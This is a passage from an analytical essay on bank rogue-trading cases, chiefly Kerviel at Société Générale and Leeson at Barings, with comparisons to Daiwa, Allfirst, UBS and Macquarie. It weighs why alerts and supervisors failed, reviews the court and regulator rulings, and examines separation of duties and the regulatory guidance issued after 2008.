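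The risk department and the accountants both began by asking Kerviel about the same eight trades. The risk department stopped when the figure disappeared. The accountants were not much more suspicious, but they had to produce a figure by a fixed date, so they could not stop there. Kerviel ran out of ways to resolve their problem, and each failed answer brought in someone more senior or further from his desk.

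Société Générale could have called Baader on 8 January as easily as it called Deutsche Bank on the 19th. Kerviel was still building his position during the eleven days between those dates.

### The odds that every alert would fail

All 38 alerts directly linked to Kerviel's fraud failed to expose it. If staff had independently had a 5% chance of uncovering the truth behind each alert, the chance of all 38 failing would have been 0.95^38, or about 14%. With a 10% chance per alert, it would have been 0.9^38, or about 2%. A bank whose staff uncovered the truth behind only one such alert in ten would therefore have been very unlucky to miss Kerviel for so long.

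The calculation assumes that every alert had the same chance, that any alert pursued to the end would have exposed the fraud, and that the alerts were independent. The last assumption is the weakest. At least five alerts in April and May 2007 concerned one invented story about expired warrants, and three in January 2008 arose from the eight forwards. More importantly, staff handled nearly all the alerts the same way. They asked the trader or people who dealt with him, and no procedure required them to check the answer.

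The table below shows how much this matters. The first column of results treats the 38 alerts as independent. In the second, all the alerts from one type of check succeed or fail together, which leaves nine independent chances. In the third, the outcome of all 38 depends on one common factor, such as whether the bank requires staff to contact the other party.

| Chance of pursuing an alert to the truth | All fail: 38 independent alerts | All fail: nine independent checks | All fail: one common factor |
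|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 2% | 39% | 90% |

The failures alone do not prove a common cause. One alert in 39 succeeded, an estimated chance of about 2.6% per alert. At that rate, 38 independent alerts would all fail about 37% of the time, so very weak checks and bad luck could explain the record. The count is also biased, because a trader caught at the second alert never generates another 37. The inspectors' account of how each department's alerts ended is better evidence of a common cause, because it shows staff following procedures that let them accept the trader's answer.

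If the alerts did share a cause, adding more checks of the same kind would have helped much less than the first column suggests. Doubling the number of alerts would have cut the chance of missing Kerviel from 14% to 2% if each had an independent 5% chance of catching him, but would have left it at 95% if they all depended on his answer. A rule requiring someone to contact the counterparty about any unexplained difference above, say, €100 million would have applied to several of the alerts from the spring and summer of 2007, months before he reached his final position.

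## What the supervisors knew and whether they tolerated it

Separation of duties lets a second person find out what a trader is doing, but it works only if that person or their manager wants to know. Leeson's and Kerviel's managers could have asked for nearly everything that later exposed the two men. The traders may have deceived them with records that a competent manager would have believed. The managers may have been negligent and not read the information they had. Or they may have been content not to ask, because the trading appeared to make money and an honest answer might have ended it.

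The same manager can be deceived, negligent or content in different months, but each explanation predicts different evidence. If managers were deceived, the papers they received should have been consistent with permitted trading. Negligence and contentment are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the manager has a figure that makes no sense and does nothing about it. But a careless manager should miss signs of wasted money about as often as signs of surprising profit, while a manager protecting a source of profit should look into the costs and leave the gains alone. The manager protecting profits may also discourage others from asking questions, which a careless one has no reason to do. Bonuses prove little by themselves, since nearly all trading managers gain from their traders' profits, including those who catch frauds.

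### Leeson's managers in Singapore and London

Leeson answered to managers in Singapore and London. James Bax, who ran the Singapore business, and Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, were directors of the company that employed him. Ron Baker ran derivatives trading, including Leeson's arbitrage, from London. The Singapore inspectors called the lines of accountability "porous and ill-defined", according to The Independent, and said that Bax and Jones took a limited view of their duties as directors.

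Dividing supervision this way has almost the opposite effect to dividing the work on a trade, because it makes problems harder to notice. The managers in Singapore could inspect the ledger and the cheques, but they had little reason to ask whether arbitrage ought to earn so much. Baker was responsible for the profits but worked far from the ledger. Somebody had to compare the profits with the ledger to see that anything was wrong, and each side could assume that the other was supervising Leeson.

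Leeson's reported profits alone should have made his supervisors suspicious. Arbitrage between two exchanges usually earns little, because any firm with access to both can trade on a price gap until it closes. Yet his reported profit for 1994 was about a seventh of what the whole group earned before bonuses.

Suppose he made ¥10 million each time he sold 2,000 SIMEX contracts against 1,000 in Osaka, as in the earlier example of a 10-point gap. At about ¥154 to the pound, he would have needed about 290 such trades in about 40 trading days to earn the £18.6 million he reported for early 1995. That is more than 14,000 SIMEX contracts a day, over half of the nearly 26,000 that Brown and Steenbeek give as the normal daily volume for all firms combined. The comparison is rough because he was also supposed to be trading bonds and short-term interest rates, but a manager could have made it without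 knowing about account 88888.

Peter Norris, the investment bank's chief executive, said afterwards that senior managers had believed the trading carried little or no risk and earned very good returns. The inspectors replied that this showed "a degree of ignorance of market reality that totally lacks credibility". Deception explains only part of what happened, because although Leeson's false reports hid his positions, the profits they showed were too large for the business they described.

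Barings' asset and liability committee in London told Leeson to reduce his positions in Nikkei, bond and Euroyen futures, but did nothing to make sure he obeyed. This looks more like negligence than tolerance, because a committee that wanted him to keep betting would be unlikely to have given the order.

### The British and Singapore reports

The two official inquiries agreed on most of what Leeson did but judged his superiors differently. In July 1995 Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the British report attributed the collapse to Leeson's concealed trading, "a total management failure at Barings", and a serious regulatory failure by the Bank of England. According to Hansard, he added that Barings would not have collapsed without all three. Eatwell was a Labour peer attacking a Conservative government, and the Board of Banking Supervision used milder wording in the report itself,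 describing managerial confusion and a serious failure of controls.

The Singapore report followed in October and put the main blame, after Leeson, on Norris and Bax. The inspectors alleged that both men had played down the £50 million gap the auditors had found. Norris denied having a long meeting with Leeson in Singapore that February, though several witnesses confirmed it had happened. The inspectors also said that Bax's sworn evidence was false in material respects. Both men denied concealing anything, but the inspectors did not accept their denials.

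The inspectors suggested that Norris had a motive: he had taken over Baring Securities after his predecessor presided over losses of £11 million, and would not have wanted a larger failure to come out. This is only a conjecture, and almost any chief executive would have had a similar motive. His conduct is better evidence. If the inspectors were right that he steered the auditors and his fellow directors away from the gap, carelessness alone does not explain what he did.

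But the alleged cover-up took place in the last few weeks, so it does little to explain why nobody had stopped Leeson in the previous two and a half years. Even someone who hid the £50 million gap may not have known that it led to a much larger loss. The inspectors did not settle why nobody had stopped him sooner. In a passage quoted in Krawiec's *Accounting for Greed* (2000), they wrote that if the group really knew nothing of account 88888 or of what its money was for, key managers must have been grossly negligent or else "blind and reckless to the truth".

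Neither inquiry was fully independent. The British one came from a board attached to the Bank of England, though it criticised the Bank. The Singapore inspectors worked for the finance ministry, and The Independent noted that their report did not mention the role of Singapore's central bank. The inspectors also accused the Bank of England of obstructing them. That dispute, as well as the evidence, may have led them to judge the London managers more harshly than the British inquiry did.

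ING, the Dutch group that bought Barings, removed 21 senior executives in May 1995. The British government later asked the courts to ban former Barings directors from running companies, and in 1998 the High Court in London disqualified Ron Baker, the deputy chairman Andrew Tuckey and the settlements director Anthony Gamby. The government accused them of incompetence, not dishonesty. The judge held that directors may delegate a task but must still understand the business well enough to supervise whoever does it. The ruling supports the charge of negligence, but it does not rule out that the directors tolerated the rogue trading, because the government did not need to prove a motive.

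### Eleven weeks without a desk head

Kerviel's first manager, Alain Declerck, let him make intraday bets on the market, which traders called "spiel". The two men were exchanging emails about these bets by November 2004. Société Générale's inspectors considered them unjustified given Kerviel's junior rank and his assignment, and found no formal record of any limit on them. The criminal charge, however, treated supervised intraday positions as an authorized use of the money the bank had given him.

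An intraday bet ends before the bank calculates its risk at night. Holding the same contracts until the next morning is much more dangerous, though the two look the same on screen at first. In July 2005 Declerck discovered that Kerviel had held about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight, unhedged. He reprimanded Kerviel informally but did not find the fictitious trades that had hidden the position. The inspectors could not ask Declerck about this because he had left the bank.

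Declerck resigned on 11 January 2007. Until 1 April, nobody supervised the desk's traders directly, because the head of Delta One, Martial Rouyère, made no interim arrangement. The desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly results, and in March Kerviel approved the result of his own main centre. During these weeks, nobody used the desk's cash statements or the tool for monitoring positions. On 12 January the bank had raised the desk's risk limit from €75 million to €125 million, according to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris.

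Kerviel started building his first very large position in index futures in late January, and by the end of March it had passed €5.5 billion. The timing suggests that the gap gave him an opportunity, but the gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the position grew more than fivefold after the new manager arrived.

That manager, Eric Cordelle, had worked on structured transactions and had no specific knowledge of trading. Rouyère knew this, and knew that the desk monitored its risks poorly, but he gave Cordelle no written instructions before November 2007. Both were occupied with a business whose volumes doubled that year, and the middle office was short of staff. They also thought that turbo warrants carried less operational risk than the desk's other products.

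Cordelle checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but false trades could make it appear to do so. He did not regularly read the analysis of profits or the list of each day's trades. The inspectors believed that reading them would have exposed the fraud. Cordelle told investigators that he had asked Kerviel and the other traders about their results and risks "50 times" and that Kerviel's answers always convinced him. Kerviel admitted that he had been evasive.

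### Earnings of €43 million

Kerviel declared trading earnings of €43 million for 2007, which was 59% of his desk's total and up from €7 million the year before. The least plausible part was the €25 million attributed to arbitrage in rival banks' warrants.

The inspectors rebuilt the arbitrage trade by trade and found that Kerviel and a colleague had together made about €5.5 million on trades that needed €916 million of futures as cover. The margin was 0.6%, and Kerviel's share of the profit was about €3.1 million. To earn €25 million at the same margin, he would have needed about €4.2 billion of futures, more than four times the two men's combined total.

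The other €22 million came from intraday bets and hidden overnight positions, but the inspectors could not separate the two. Kerviel used the same portfolios for both and often moved profits between them. If he bought 1,000 contracts on Monday and 500 on Tuesday morning and then sold 300 that afternoon, nobody could say which purchase the sale had closed.

Kerviel's managers had explanations for the €25 million figure. Rouyère told investigators that it had seemed a lot, but that barrier products paid very well when prices jumped overnight. Cordelle thought the intraday bets and the positions left over when warrants lapsed had produced much of it. Kerviel said he had told Cordelle that 80% of his result came from directional trading, and Cordelle confirmed this when the two were questioned together.

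So Cordelle knew that most of the profit did not come from the low-risk arbitrage meant to produce it, and he accepted the bets as long as they ended each day within the limit. This is good evidence that he tolerated unsuitable risk, but it does little to show that he knew of anything on the scale of €30 billion. The €25 million was unusual for Kerviel's job but not for the trading floor, since it ranked him only fifteenth among the 143 proprietary traders in the arbitrage division.

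The managers were also slow to react to things that brought them no benefit. Kerviel's main centre paid €6.2 million in brokers' commissions, equal to 28% of its annual earnings, and no one studied the bill closely. In October 2007 the risk department told Cordelle and Rouyère that the desk had exceeded its limit by €10 million because Kerviel was holding shares overnight. Cordelle did not ask why. Rouyère raised Kerviel's refusal to take holidays four times but never made him go. Still, a manager who wanted to protect Kerviel would hardly have pressed him to take time off, which would have let a colleague see his books. Overall, this looks more like inattention than selective blindness.

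### Kerviel's claim that his superiors knew

Kerviel admitted the false trades but said his superiors knew what he was doing. He pointed to the large cash surplus in his main centre at the end of 2007, and said Cordelle had looked at the balance and remarked that it was good Kerviel was not short of cash. Cordelle answered that cash was no measure of profit. Kerviel also told the court that anyone could find all his trades in Eliot in three clicks. The inspectors did not dispute that the trades could be found, since they faulted Cordelle for not looking.

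His own statements weaken the claim. He told investigators that he had hidden his breaches of the limit from Cordelle, and that he had never told his superiors about the positions of €30 billion and €50 billion. He said that when they received notice of a large exposure in the morning, he entered a false trade without telling them. He called the 2007 profit too enormous to declare. He did not say until his last confrontation with Cordelle that the two of them had discussed his hidden positions and profits throughout the year, which Cordelle denied.

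When his manager, Cordelle, did not react to the Eurex letters, Kerviel took the silence as consent, partly because Cordelle stood to gain from Kerviel's results. Kerviel may have believed this, but Cordelle could also have been silent because he had not read the letters. He said he had not read the first one until the police showed it to him.

Société Générale has always denied the claim. Its inspectors found that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. The inspectors were judging their own employer, though they were hard on its managers. Kerviel's admissions to investigators are more persuasive, because he had strong reason to say the opposite.

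### The regulator and the courts

The French courts and the banking regulator considered the affair repeatedly over thirteen years.

| Date | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2008 | Commission bancaire | Reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million |
| 5 October 2010 | Paris criminal court | Convicted Kerviel and ordered him to pay €4.9 billion |
| 24 October 2012 | Paris appeal court | Upheld the judgment |
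| 19 March 2014 | Cour de cassation, the highest court | Upheld the conviction but struck down the damages |
| 7 June 2016 | Employment tribunal | Held that the bank had acted too late against Kerviel |
| 23 September 2016 | Versailles appeal court | Cut the damages to €1 million |
| 19 December 2018 | Paris appeal court | Reversed the employment tribunal |
| 17 March 2021 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the 2018 ruling |

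In its decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), the regulator found serious failures by Kerviel's direct managers. It said they had not properly analysed gains that his authorised trades could hardly explain, especially in the last quarter of 2007. It also found that trading assistants were not, in practice, independent enough of traders.

As at Barings, some of the warnings had come from inside the bank. Its internal auditors had recommended tighter controls on confirmations and on changed or cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to act because it underestimated the risk. It had also dropped the daily check on provisions in 2006, when it automated the monthly one. The bank was fined less than a thousandth of the loss for these weaknesses. Revue Banque noted that the sanction did not rule on whether there had been a fraud.

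In 2010 the Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, according to Investment Week's *SocGen rogue trader Kerviel sentenced to five years in prison*. In 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction but rejected the damages award. Le Club des juristes (2016) explains that the appeal court had found that the bank's own faults helped the fraud grow, but ignored them when it set the damages.

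When the Versailles court reconsidered the damages, Kerviel's side was alleging that the bank had actively taken part in the fraud. According to *Affaire Kerviel* (Dufour, 2016), the court replied that Kerviel could not explain why the bank would have instigated such insane risks, why it would have chosen him, or why he had worked so hard to hide them. This is a good answer to the claim that the bank was behind the trades, but a weaker one to the suggestion that his managers preferred not to look. A trader might need to deceive the control departments even if his own boss was happy not to ask questions.

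The same court called the bank's internal checks "woefully inadequate", according to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016). In a passage that Kerviel's lawyers later cited, the judges attributed the failures to managerial choices that favoured risk-taking for profit, rather than to isolated lapses. They set the bank's loss at €4,915,610,154 and ordered Kerviel to pay €1 million of it. Dufour thought the result suited the case but raised questions of legal principle.

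Société Générale (2016) welcomed the ruling because it recognised his liability and confirmed the size of the loss. Mediapart, in *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund* (2016), took it as proof that presenting the bank as a victim had been "pure fiction", and reported that the bank might have to give back tax relief on the loss. The judgment does not fully support either reading, because a bank can be the victim of a fraud and still have chosen the weak controls that made it possible.

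Kerviel's employment case came closest to deciding when the bank knew about his misconduct. A French employer normally has two months from learning of misconduct to begin disciplinary action, and Société Générale summoned Kerviel on 25 January 2008. *Kerviel c. Société générale* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018) dates the employment tribunal's decision in his favour to June 2016. The tribunal held that the bank had acted too late, which implied that it had known of the misconduct before late November 2007.

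The appeal court disagreed in 2018, and the Cour de cassation (2021) upheld its decision. Both reasoned that the criminal conviction had already settled the question, since it rested on a finding that Kerviel had hidden his activities from the bank. They also held that the serious failings in the bank's controls did not make his misconduct less grave. The 2021 judgment appears to be the last ruling in the case as of 2026.

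The later courts therefore did not examine the managers' knowledge afresh. Their rulings add legal authority to the criminal courts' finding, but no new evidence. The finding also concerns the activities Kerviel concealed, not the intraday bets his managers openly allowed.

### Krawiec's argument that banks tolerate rogue trading

In *Accounting for Greed*, written after Barings and before Kerviel, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that banks would not eliminate rogue trading, because managers had consciously decided to tolerate some of it. Most commentators at the time blamed faulty controls and expected banks to learn from one another's disasters.

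She distinguishes between limits on risk and limits on losses. A manager might let a successful trader exceed a risk limit because managers and shareholders also did well when the trader did. The trader typically received 10 to 12% of his net profits as a bonus. If the bet failed, he might lose his job, but the bank bore the loss. Successful traders also received less scrutiny, which made it easier for them to take more risk and remain successful.

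It is harder to see why a manager would let a trader hide losses, and Krawiec turns to psychology for an explanation. In experiments by B. M. Staw, people gave more money to a failing corporate division if they had originally chosen to fund it than if somebody else had. Other studies found that people rated an employee's work more highly if they had hired that employee. Krawiec thinks Barings's managers had similar trouble judging Leeson objectively because they had recruited and promoted him. She quotes his remark that "they wanted to believe", though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

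She also thinks stopping all rogue trading would be expensive, because the greed, independence and appetite for risk that lead to it also make traders profitable. In the mid-1990s, the investment bank Salomon Brothers tried to pay many employees up to half their earnings in shares they could not sell for five years. It lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later dropped the plan.

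Krawiec says her ideas are preliminary and need testing. Public cases are a biased sample, because a rogue trader who makes money may never be discovered. Her inference that managers cooperated in some of the risks is based partly on their implausible claims of ignorance, but gross negligence would produce equally implausible claims. Her psychological explanation also doesn't fit easily with a conscious decision to accept a trader's faults, because a manager who cannot see those faults has not weighed them.

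Her argument about cost explains some failures better than others. Paying traders differently may drive the good ones away, and checking every trade in detail would be expensive. But Barings could have had someone other than Leeson sign the SIMEX reconciliation at almost no cost, and Société Générale could have phoned Baader. Banks that had carefully compared costs and benefits would presumably have made these checks.

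The collapse of Barings did not prevent Société Générale's loss thirteen years later, which fits her prediction that banks would not fix the problem themselves. Her later article, *The Return of the Rogue*, criticised international regulators for still relying on banks to police their own operational risk.

The Kerviel case poses another problem for her argument. His managers could not have tolerated his €1.5 billion profit for the sake of their bonuses, because he hid nearly all of it from the results the bank used to set those bonuses. They could, however, have been tempted not to question the €22 million of declared earnings that his legitimate arbitrage did not explain.

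## Other rogue traders as a test of separation of duties

Kerviel's case proves that a trader need not run settlement, as Leeson did, to build up a large hidden loss. But Société Générale may have been unusual, and two cases are weak evidence of how much protection separation gives. Official investigators have looked closely at four other rogue traders: Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa Bank in New York, John Rusnak at Allfirst in Baltimore, and Kweku Adoboli at UBS and Travis Klein at Macquarie, both in London.

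### Daiwa: trading and custody

Iguchi joined Daiwa's New York branch as an administrative clerk in 1976 and began trading in 1984, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. He traded US government bonds and also ran the custody department, which held securities for the branch and its customers. In July 1995 he sent Daiwa's president a written confession that he had lost about $1.1 billion over 11 years. The Federal Reserve (1995) based its charges against the bank largely on that confession.

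Leeson had to keep asking London for cash, but Iguchi could raise it himself by selling bonds held in custody, some of which belonged to customers. He falsified the branch's records to hide the sales. This may be why he hid his losses for 11 years and Leeson for less than three. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the losses came from about 30,000 trades, or roughly 11 every working day.

Federal and New York State examiners criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve alleged that he still controlled custody and some of the trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, later admitted that "some clues were missed". The examiners had told Daiwa to end the double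 role, but had not focused on the possibility that the role was being used to hide the misuse of customers' assets. Barings had also promised its auditors in 1994 that it would end Leeson's double role, and it broke that promise.

Iguchi pleaded guilty that October and accused at least two senior managers of urging him to continue the cover-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995). Daiwa denied this, but it had waited from July until September to tell the authorities about the loss.

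### Allfirst: a back office that skipped some confirmations

Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, which belonged to Allied Irish Banks, and lost heavily on the yen from about 1997. Allfirst had a separate back office, whose policy was to confirm every trade. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) explains how Rusnak hid the losses. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had about a month and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

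Rusnak entered fictitious options in pairs. Suppose he records selling one option that expires that day and buying another that expires in a month, each for $20 million (an invented figure). The two premiums cancel, so no cash moves. By the next morning, the option he "sold" has expired and dropped off the books, but the one he "bought" is still there. The bank now appears to own a $20 million asset that it never paid for, which can hide a $20 million loss. Shortly before the second option expires, he enters a new pair to keep the loss hidden.

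Anyone who understood options and looked at such a pair should have seen it was absurd. An option that lasts a month ought to cost more than one that lasts a day. The options were also "deep in the money", meaning the holder could exercise them at a large profit, so no real buyer would have let the one-day option lapse. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began.

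At first Rusnak forged confirmations for these trades. He mostly stopped in September 1998, because he had persuaded the employee who confirmed his trades to skip the pairs. He apparently argued that they involved no net payment, and that checking them would mean telephoning in the middle of the night because the supposed counterparties were in Tokyo and Singapore.

The internal auditors came close to finding the gap. In August 2000 they sampled 25 treasury transactions to see whether staff had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so a sample of five options would have had a better than 95% chance of including a false one.

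The middle office was separate too, but Rusnak supplied much of the data it used. The exchange rates for valuing his positions passed through his own computer, because Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a direct feed from Reuters to the back office. A risk analyst who discovered this in July 2000 wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she and a colleague obtained the spreadsheet the following year, they found that the cells for the yen and the euro were not taking their figures from Reuters. Rusnak had used false rates, but nobody went back to check for them when staff eventually fixed the feed.

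Rusnak also supplied a list of late trades for the calculation of value at risk. Many of these trades were imaginary and reduced his apparent exposure. Allied Irish later sampled 58 days and found that he had used imaginary trades on 52 of them. Comparing the list with the next day's trades would have exposed the imaginary ones.

Allfirst's three offices had different heads, but all three reported to the treasurer, who was responsible for both profitable trading and the controls on it. Rusnak's immediate boss defended him against questions from the back office. The hidden loss grew from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001.

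Routine checks on trade confirmations exposed Rusnak's losses. In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations and, by his own account, told the employee to confirm all such trades. At the end of January he found that the employee had not done so. The employee telephoned the Asian banks that night, and those he reached either had no record of the options or did not trade them at all. Rusnak then produced 12 written confirmations, which he had made on his computer and stored in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and kept trying to reach the banks. On Monday 4 February Rusnak did not come to work. The total loss was $691.2 million.

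The separate back office caught him within days of starting to do its job, which it had neglected for more than three years.

### UBS: staff who helped the trader clear his differences

Adoboli had worked in UBS's back office before he became a trader. He dealt in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and lost $2.3 billion, mostly on share-index futures. Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), described his methods in its *Final Notice* (2012). He entered real futures trades late, invented ETF trades that would not settle for some time, and booked false futures trades with a counterparty called "internal". The system did not require him to specify which part of the bank "internal" was, or require a matching entry there.

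UBS's operations division, which reconciled and confirmed the trades, noticed some of the resulting differences. One stayed on its daily list from mid-July 2011 until August, when Adoboli reversed the position. A junior employee accepted his explanation. The FSA found a culture of helping traders clear differences rather than questioning them, and staff had come to expect many differences from this desk.

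The finance division also failed to challenge Adoboli adequately. In August 2011 he asked it to leave a total of $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of his daily results while he corrected supposed errors, and a junior controller agreed. The desk's managers had not asked how its revenue had risen from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011 alone.

UBS had also built a computer system to alert supervisors to cancelled, amended and late trades. After the desk moved to a new division in April 2011, the reports on ETF trades went to its former supervisor. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders.

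UBS had studied Kerviel's case, and in July 2008 it reviewed its exposure to rogue trading. It found weaknesses in how its control staff challenged traders and suggested a closer look at the ETF business. Adoboli was hiding trades by that December. Two years later, a follow-up review concluded that communication and training had dealt with the staff's weaknesses, and that the ETF business needed no special review because auditors had recently covered the desk. UBS learned of the fraud on 14 September 2011, when Adoboli admitted it to an accountant who had been questioning his trades. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

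### Macquarie: a gap that each check left to another

Klein recorded 426 fictitious trades at the Australian bank Macquarie between June 2020 and February 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA, named him and his metals and bulk commodities desk in *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024). Its *Final Notice* (2024) sets out the details and describes him as relatively junior.

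Every evening, Macquarie's operations staff compared the trades in the bank's system with the exchanges' record. They left out trades with a future clearing date, and no other check covered those. Klein gave his false trades a future clearing date and kept moving it forward. These changes should have stood out, because he made 9,269 (70%) of the 13,311 cancellations, amendments and backdated entries on his desk up to December 2021. But until May 2021, the summary that supervisors received excluded exchange-traded futures. After that, the system marked changes to these trades as already explained, on the assumption that the evening comparison had checked them.

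The staff who reconciled Klein's profit had told him that they investigated backdated trades only when the effect was above $50,000, so he used offsetting false trades to stay below that amount. The valuation team was supposed to check part of his valuation against brokers' quotes, but it took many of these quotes directly from him, and 46 of the quotes he sent were false.

Two outside reviews had pointed to weaknesses in Macquarie's controls on unauthorised trading by January 2020, five months before the false trades began. The project to fix them had too few dedicated staff and no clear plan. A routine report eventually showed that Klein had broken a limit, because he had closed a trade and reopened it the same day. He confessed the next day. Closing his positions cost $57.8 million, far less than in the other cases.

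### The six cases together

| Trader and bank | Combined duties | Back-office experience | Missing confirmation or comparison | Duration | Loss | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson, Barings | Trading and settlement | Yes | He controlled confirmations himself | 2 years 8 months | £927 million | He fled, and colleagues found the account |
| Iguchi, Daiwa | Trading and custody | Yes, as a clerk | Not stated; he falsified records | 11 years | $1.1 billion | His confession |
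| Rusnak, Allfirst | No | None reported | Pairs of options with Asian banks | About 4 to 5 years | $691 million | Calls to the supposed counterparties |
| Kerviel, Société Générale | No | Middle office only | Trades with late start dates, group companies or placeholders | 2 years 6 months | €4.9 billion | Questions about regulatory capital, then a call to the supposed counterparty |
| Adoboli, UBS | No | Yes | "Internal" trades needed no matching entry | 2 years 9 months | $2.3 billion | His admission, after an accountant's questions |
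| Klein, Macquarie | No | Not stated | Trades with future clearing dates | 20 months | $58 million | A routine report on limits |

Four of the six traders ran up large hidden losses without controlling the records, so such a loss does not require one person to hold both jobs. Putting the jobs in separate departments is also not enough to prevent one.

The four entries of "No" oversimplify slightly. Rusnak supplied the exchange rates used to value his positions and Klein supplied brokers' quotes, so each did part of the checking himself. Allfirst's separate offices also reported to one treasurer. It may be right that these banks never really separated the duties and that real separation would have worked, but this claim risks becoming true by definition if every undetected fraud counts as proof that the separation was not real. It is better to name a specific practice in advance, such as having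 someone other than the trader ask the counterparty whether a trade exists. Allfirst's policy met that standard, but the check failed because one employee did not follow the policy. At UBS and Macquarie, the systems themselves let some false trades through without a match.

The table cannot show how well separation works in general, because it contains only discovered frauds, and nobody counts the attempts that separation stopped or discouraged. Small frauds that a clerk catches in the first week rarely lead to a public report. Suppose that one attempt in five ends in a large hidden loss at banks that combine the duties, but only one in 200 at banks that separate them. Ten attempts at banks with combined duties and 800 at banks with separate ones would produce the table's two and four large losses, even though separation had cut the chance of success fortyfold. If there were only 20 attempts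 at the banks with separate duties, the same four losses would mean that separation had made no difference.

The sizes of the losses and the durations of the frauds are just as hard to interpret. The two largest losses were at Société Générale and UBS, which separated duties, but both banks were also much bigger than Barings and could fund larger positions. Iguchi had combined duties and went undetected for 11 years, which suggests that combining duties delays detection, but Leeson also had combined duties and was found out sooner than Rusnak, who did not.

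In four of the six cases, the trader had worked in the back or middle office. That experience clearly helped Kerviel and probably helped the other three. It would be evidence that traders with this background pose a higher risk only if less than two-thirds of all comparable traders had started there, and the investigations do not give that figure. Rusnak, who had traded currency options since 1986, learned the weaknesses of Allfirst's controls although he is not reported to have worked in the back or middle office.

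### When the checker gains from the lie

A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of a second person better than a collection of scandals can. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi asked one participant to roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, up to €6 for a pair of sixes. The pairs reported a match about four times in five, although honest pairs would match only about one time in six.

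People who rolled and reported both numbers alone claimed a match a little over half the time, so adding a second person made the lying worse. Players lied less when they no longer gained equally from a match, and it made little difference whose pay the experimenters changed.

The experiment is a fairly distant model of a bank. The second player was a partner rather than a checker, could not see the first player's die, and had no duty to report anything. The stakes were a few euros, and nobody faced punishment. It is better evidence about shared rewards than about separation of duties, since a clerk on a fixed salary does not share a trader's bonus.

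But some of the checkers did stand to gain from the trader's success. When Allfirst's back office questioned the options in February 2002, Rusnak's boss warned that losing Rusnak's profits would force job cuts in the back office. At UBS, some middle-office staff hoped to move to the trading floor, and the FSA thought this might have led them to side with the traders. Splitting a task between two people does not give them different interests, so a bank also has to do that through pay, promotion and reporting lines.

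### What regulators asked for after 2008

The FSA responded to Kerviel's fraud within weeks, urging banks in March 2008 to make traders take a continuous two-week holiday (Berry, 2008, *Forced holidays could be key to beating the rogue traders*). A colleague has to take over a trader's book when the trader is really away. Kerviel had taken hardly any holiday, and Allfirst had let Rusnak trade while on holiday.

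The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the European Banking Authority, went further in October 2010. It expected national regulators to put its guidelines into effect by 30 June 2011, according to the announcement of CEBS's *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2010). Malta's regulator reproduced the principles in MFSA's *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2011). Several of them correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

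- Banks should reconcile changes in margin with the positions on their books. Neither Barings nor Société Générale had done this.
- They should keep the nominal value of positions under strict control, for example through limits. Both banks had limited only the net risk.
- Control staff should have the "understanding, skill, authority and incentive" to challenge traders.
- Reporting systems should alert management to suspicious operations.

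The guidelines also covered traders' limits and the recording of their conversations, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010).

CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) lists the banks' objections to some of the detail, with CEBS's replies. The banks pointed out that no one can "guarantee" a segregation of duties, and CEBS changed the wording to "provide for". They worried that two weeks of compulsory leave might conflict with national labour laws. CEBS replied that a "desk holiday" would do, in which the employee keeps working but has no access to the front office's systems. One respondent said that labour law made it hard to closely monitor people who moved between the front, middle and back offices. CEBS kept the point but clarified that it applied to the change of position. So the supervisors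 had seen the risk posed by a trader with Kerviel's background, though they left banks a good deal of freedom in how to deal with it.

These rules came after Kerviel's fraud, so his case cannot test them, and they did not prevent the later cases. Adoboli's losses grew during the summer when the European guidelines were due to take effect. When the FCA fined Macquarie £13 million in 2024, it counted against the bank the fact that the FSA had published warnings in 2008.

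In October 2025 the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, issued its own voluntary guidance, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FMSB Statement of Good Practice on Unauthorised Trading Frameworks* (2025) reported. FMSB's July draft, *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), noted that published guidance was still limited, partly because regulators had often given their detailed comments to individual banks in private.

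The draft defines separation by what employees are able to do, which is stricter than separating them on an organisation chart. People who trade should be unable to perform confirmations, reconciliations, payments or settlements, or to "adversely influence" them, and banks should review what computer access employees keep when they change jobs. Under the draft, banks should also combine the warning signs that different departments hold on each trader. Doing so would have shown one person most of Kerviel's 74 alerts, and would have made Klein's share of his desk's amended trades hard to miss.

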